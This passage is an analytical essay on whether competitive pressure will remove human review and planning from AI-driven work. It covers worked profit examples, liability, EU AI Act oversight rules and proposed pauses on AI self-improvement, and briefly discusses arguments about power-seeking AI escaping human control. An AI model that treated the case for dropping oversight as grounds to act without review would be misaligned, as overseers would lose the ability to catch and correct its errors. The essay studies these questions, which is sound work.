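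Open-source software projects keep human reviewers even when the queue is long. According to the Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026), contributors to the main Rust repository had 1,281 pull requests open in August 2026, and language models had worsened an old shortage of people willing to review. The project explains that reviewers mostly decide whether a change is a good idea, and that "reviewing is made of decisions". Sumner could use tests to check whether the new Bun behaved like the old one, but the Rust team can't use a test suite to decide what their language should become. In such cases the reviewer also does part of the planner's job, so even an AI that found every bug would leave much of the queue.

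Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility for a proof belong to people. *Transformation* describes a new site for research papers, Hexagon, where a person must take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. Such a requirement adds little time, since the responsible person doesn't have to check 17 million lines, but by itself it also adds little accuracy. That person can still leave the checking to the machine, as happened with the Riemann proof, so a formal human role doesn't show that a person is slowing the work or improving it.

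### Missing failures and missing comparisons

People tend to write up projects that go well, so we know of the successes but not how many attempts there were. An engineer who spent $165,000 on a port that never passed its tests would have less reason to publish an account. Sumner and Alpöge work for the company whose model they used, and GitHub sells the agent that rebuilt its own software.

Microsoft reported its coding agent's attempts as well as its successes, which is rare. In ten months, the agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository of .NET, a widely used set of programming tools, and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. The other 343 include work that people reviewed and rejected, and possibly some that was still open. Reporting only the 535 would make both the agent and its supervisors look more productive than they were.

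Accidents that happen are better documented than accidents that people prevent. A government investigates and publishes its findings when a missile crew kills two allied airmen. But there may be no public record when a crew holds its fire and the suspicious blip turns out to be a friendly jet, or when a trader switches off a faulty program in time. Published failures are therefore weak evidence of how often people prevent them.

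None of these cases has a control group either. Sumner's year and Toub's "year or two" for a whole team are estimates by the people who led the projects, and no second team did the same port by hand. For Bun, Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. If so, the agents mainly made a new project possible, rather than saving a year of work. Larger collections of records, such as Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, avoid selecting only famous successes, but everyone in those records was using the agent and chose their own tasks. Measuring what Alpöge contributed would require giving the same model the same starting ideas and letting it work alone, and now that the proof is public, a new model may have it in its training data.

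## Does competition push the human out?

Trading firms, many users of Claude Code and the company that automatically approved some pull requests all gave up human decisions that slowed them down. If competition forces other organisations to do the same, they could remove people from the work even where people improve the result.

### The argument in four steps

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares AIs that only advise, leaving people to approve and carry out each action, with AIs that act by themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats firms' choices among AI systems as a kind of evolution. Their combined argument about human approval has four steps:

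1. Human approval costs time and money.
2. A firm that drops approval can therefore earn more than a firm that keeps it.
3. Firms that keep approval lose ground until they drop it too or go out of business.
4. So once AI can plan well enough, human approval disappears.

Gwern supports the early steps with Amdahl's law. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, that limits how much a faster program can help. As the AI improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, so it may accept a replacement that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper. People can also be hard to find, and Gwern cites the US Air Force's struggle to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

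Hendrycks tells a hypothetical story of how the change could happen inside a firm. At first, overseers check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the firm removes the checks to save effort. Next, a firm whose AI has made good advertisements from detailed descriptions finds it more efficient to ask for "a new marketing campaign" and leave the rest to the AI. Eventually it may give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. People first stop reviewing the AI's work and later give up most of the planning. Firms that resist these changes lose to competitors that adopt them.

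A year without corrections is weaker evidence of the AI's reliability than it seems, because the overseers may have stopped noticing errors. That makes the story more worrying and also more plausible as a prediction of what firms will do.

Gwern's conclusion is milder than step 4. Gwern writes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the change, but that the pressure would remain.

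### When is AI good enough?

"Well enough" could mean that the AI plans as well as the person it replaces, or that the AI alone does as well as the AI and person together. In some experiments the AI alone already does at least that well, so removing the person does not lower quality. But a firm may also profit from dropping review while the AI alone still makes worse decisions, if it is fast enough to make up for its mistakes.

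Suppose a firm settles small insurance claims and earns 10 on each decision. When a person reviews every decision, the firm makes 100 a day, with 1% wrong. Without review, it makes 1,000 a day, with 3% wrong. If each error costs the firm $L$, its daily profit is

$$\text{with review: } 1{,}000 - L \qquad\qquad \text{without review: } 10{,}000 - 30L$$

Dropping review brings in another 9,000 a day and causes 29 more errors a day. The firm gains from this as long as each error costs it less than about 310 (9,000/29).

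Suppose a person working without AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, and the AI starts at 15% and steadily improves. If an error costs the firm 100, dropping review becomes more profitable once the AI's error rate falls to about 9%, long before it matches the unaided person at 2% or the composite at 1%. So a firm could remove its reviewers while the AI still made more than four times as many mistakes per decision as an unaided person. If an error costs 500, dropping review becomes more profitable only once the AI's error rate falls below 1.9%, slightly after it matches the unaided person.

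The example also assumes that the firm can find ten times as many claims to settle. If it has only 100 a day, dropping review adds two errors a day and saves only the reviewer's pay. If that pay is 300 a day, the firm gains only when an error costs it less than 150. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where demand is large and unmet, and the marketplaces for new applications suggest that extra output doesn't always sell.

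### The cost of approval and specialised tools

Step 1 is true of nearly any job, but approval can take too little time to matter. An hour of review is 2.5% of a 40-hour job, and few firms would give up a useful check to save that. If AI cuts the other 39 hours to four, the same hour is 20% of the job. Review time that firms ignore today can therefore become worth cutting, even if the reviewer gets no slower.

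Gwern also argues that AIs that act will become more intelligent than AIs that only advise, because they can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a question. An AI that can act can also refrain from acting, so it should be able to do whatever an adviser can.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that the two kinds of AI specialise more than they compete. Barak thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions from a fixed body of data, which requires no actions. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into this kind of training, and described the rest as a light adapter that made the model useful as a chatbot.

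That example is out of date, since developers now spend far more computation on training models by trial and error. Even if Barak is right about where the intelligence comes from, an agent could take a person's place in consulting a specialised tool and acting on its answer. Barak accepts that agents will be useful and doesn't argue that people must always stay in the loop. The objection therefore weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but not the claim about speed.

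### Who pays for the mistakes

Step 2 depends on how much of the harm from an error falls on the firm. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused might lose their home, while the firm only has to handle a complaint. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm, it has a reason to drop review whenever the full harm per error is below about 3,100. The table shows the result per day, leaving out the reviewer's pay. The last two columns subtract the full harm from the firm's earnings, no matter who suffers it.

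| Full harm per error | Firm's profit with review | Firm's profit without | Overall gain with review | Overall gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 990 | 9,700 | 900 | 7,000 |
| 500 | 950 | 8,500 | 500 | −5,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | −4,000 | −140,000 |

At 100 per error, dropping review is better for everyone overall. At 500, the firm makes about nine times as much without review, but then it does more harm than good. At 5,000, the firm keeps its reviewer, though even the reviewed service does more harm than it earns.

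In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The first popular AI products produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, more work enters what they call the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do a task cheaply but checking the result is too expensive. It may then be rational for a firm to use the work unchecked, because the firm keeps the gain while others bear much of the risk.

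They expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well. Firms that automate entry-level work stop training the juniors who would have become experts, and today's experts record what they know in data that trains their replacements.

This is a theory, and its forecast depends on verification remaining difficult. Verification was easy for the Riemann proof, which a computer could check, but firms can rarely state their goals as precisely as a theorem. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. The NOHARM trial suggests that using models from different companies reduces this problem.

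Liability can change the firm's calculation. The firm in the example bears a tenth of the harm from its errors, so it keeps its reviewer only once the full harm per error passes 3,100. If courts made it bear half the harm, that threshold would fall to about 620. If it bore all the harm, the threshold would be 310, the point at which review becomes worthwhile for everyone. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, severe harms, and they expect a market in insuring the work of agents.

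Some opponents of AI regulation also favour liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval. The European Union's new strict product liability rules, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, start on 9 December 2026.

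Liability works less well for the largest harms. A firm worth 10 million that causes a billion in damage can pay at most 1% of it. Liability also works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, as with a security hole that stays hidden for years. An insurer could help with large losses by requiring human review as a condition of cover, but only if it can estimate the risk.

### Do careful firms lose ground?

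Step 3 requires firms that drop review to push prices down as well as earn more, because a careful firm could survive on a lower profit than its rivals. Suppose an error costs the firm 50 and the reviewer is paid 300 a day. With review, the firm makes a profit of 650 a day. Then its rivals drop review and supply many more decisions, and the price of each decision falls from 10 to 3. The careful firm now loses 50 a day, while each rival makes 1,500. It has to copy them or close, although its own work hasn't changed.

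But if customers will still pay 10 for a reviewed decision, the careful firm keeps making 650. So step 3 holds only where customers don't value review or can't tell whether it happened. Catalini and colleagues expect trusted results to become a competitive advantage, which would make verification a source of profit.

Aviation and nuclear power are the main historical evidence against step 3. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that both became much safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines compete partly on safety, and one that neglects it can lose a lot of money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics predicted that competition to build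 cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

Boudry and Friederich attribute such results to customers' preferences, regulation and liability, so their examples show that competition is compatible with safety when those are strong. They also say AI differs in two ways: it has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. AI failures can also be less visible than a plane crash, since a wrongly refused loan may look the same as a correct refusal.

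They mainly dispute another of Hendrycks's conclusions, that competition will produce selfish, power-seeking AI. They reply that people decide which AI systems to copy and release, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and that many dogs are obedient because breeders wanted obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves and competed without human control would be very dangerous. But human control over selection doesn't protect the human reviewer, because a firm with an obedient, reliable agent has less reason to pay someone to approve the agent's actions.

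In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Hendrycks offered no formal model. He asks for one in which people choose the AIs that please them and can set contracts that reward an AI for good work. In the insurance example, the AI does have to please its buyer, but the example still ends without review because the buyer is the firm, and the people the AI harms have no say.

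Contracts are a more promising answer. In standard economic theory, an employer can get ideal work from someone who doesn't mind risk by having them keep all the gains and bear all the losses. But an AI that owns nothing can't bear a loss, so the contract would have to bind the company that supplies it, which makes the problem one of liability again. Cowen's complaint is still a fair objection to the broader forecast, since an invented example can't show how many industries resemble it or how soon they would change.

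Firms also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" among AI companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is an interested party's account, and Amodei agrees that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

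The software records neither confirm nor refute step 3, because they don't show whether firms that kept up human review lost customers to firms that cut it back.

### Fewer approvals or none

Even if steps 1 to 3 hold, step 4 is too strong, because a firm can review only some decisions. Suppose the insurer's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and sends the 100 most doubtful to a person. These include 18 of the AI's 30 errors, and the reviewer corrects 12 of them. The firm still earns 10,000, and now has 18 errors instead of 30.

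With a reviewer paid 300 a day, this arrangement beats having no review if an error costs the firm more than 25, and beats reviewing every decision if an error costs less than about 530. Between those two figures, competition would push the firm to drop nine tenths of its approvals but keep its reviewer.

Better AI raises the minimum error cost at which a reviewer is worth paying. If the AI made a tenth as many errors and flagged them equally well, the reviewer would correct about 1.2 a day, and an error would have to cost the firm more than 250 to justify the same pay. Firms would then keep a reviewer only where mistakes are expensive or where one reviewer can cover many more agents.

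People may keep the job of planning for longer, because someone has to decide what the work is for. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich", in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They consider this arrangement fragile because it relies on a shrinking and overstretched group of experts.

Competition could also affect the choice of goals. An owner who gives up profit for some other aim may lose ground to one who lets an AI pursue only profit, just as a firm that pays for review may lose ground to one that doesn't. But an owner without close rivals, or with customers who share the aim, can keep deciding. The argument is therefore strongest for routine approvals in crowded markets and much weaker for the choice of what a firm should do.

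### What the law requires

A law can stop the race described in step 3 by imposing the same burden on every competitor. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. An agent that writes ordinary business software would not normally count as high-risk.

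The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so in some uses it might be enough for one person to watch thousands of automatic decisions and be able to halt them. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

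These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an amendment passed in 2026 moved the start date for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards for compliance were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on how providers manage quality. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

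It is also unclear how a regulator would recognise good oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", and predicts that testing compliance will be complex. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since in the flight simulation, teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

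A firm could therefore meet a duty of oversight with a person who rarely changes anything. That would add cost but little protection, and rivals in countries without the duty would avoid the cost. Still, a foreign firm that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to follow the same rules, so the duty protects careful firms within that market.

### Slowing down on purpose

Competitive pressure to remove people could matter most in AI development. In recursive self-improvement, AI models help to build better models, which help to build the next ones. People who inspect each model slow this process, and a company that leaves them out could pull ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

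Leaders of AI companies have asked for limits on this race. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, even if it hurt them. In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring a company that trains a model much more capable than earlier ones to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

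Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other parts of the plan. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's release or further training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Models that crossed set levels of capability would need matching gains in safety.

A fixed wait has more effect as AI gets faster. If a generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. However fast the machines became, no more than about six generations a year could build directly on one another. (This assumes that no useful work happens during the wait.)

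That assumption is the plan's weak point. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A rule that also limited research with older models would cause a longer delay but would be closer to the pause that Amodei opposes.

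Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment, and the model can still do safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. This matches the prediction in step 3 that a company will choose a shorter wait than it thinks is right while its rivals have none. But Anthropic has accepted other delays despite the competition. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

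In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that over six more generations of models the waits would add up to 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei argues that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of their disagreement is about how likely disaster is and whether one company's restraint would change what the others do.

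Other critics think the plan goes too far. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the established companies it is supposed to control. The plan would spare small firms because it covers only companies at or near the frontier. But a challenger about to catch up would face the same audits and waits as the leaders, probably with less money to cover the costs.

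A national law also doesn't bind foreign competitors. Parekh cites Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If research stopped completely during each wait, three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead. Gould and Bostock estimate, though, that the whole 60-day rule would set labs back about four months. A delay that short makes the rule look weak as a safety measure, but its effect on the American lead also looks tolerable.
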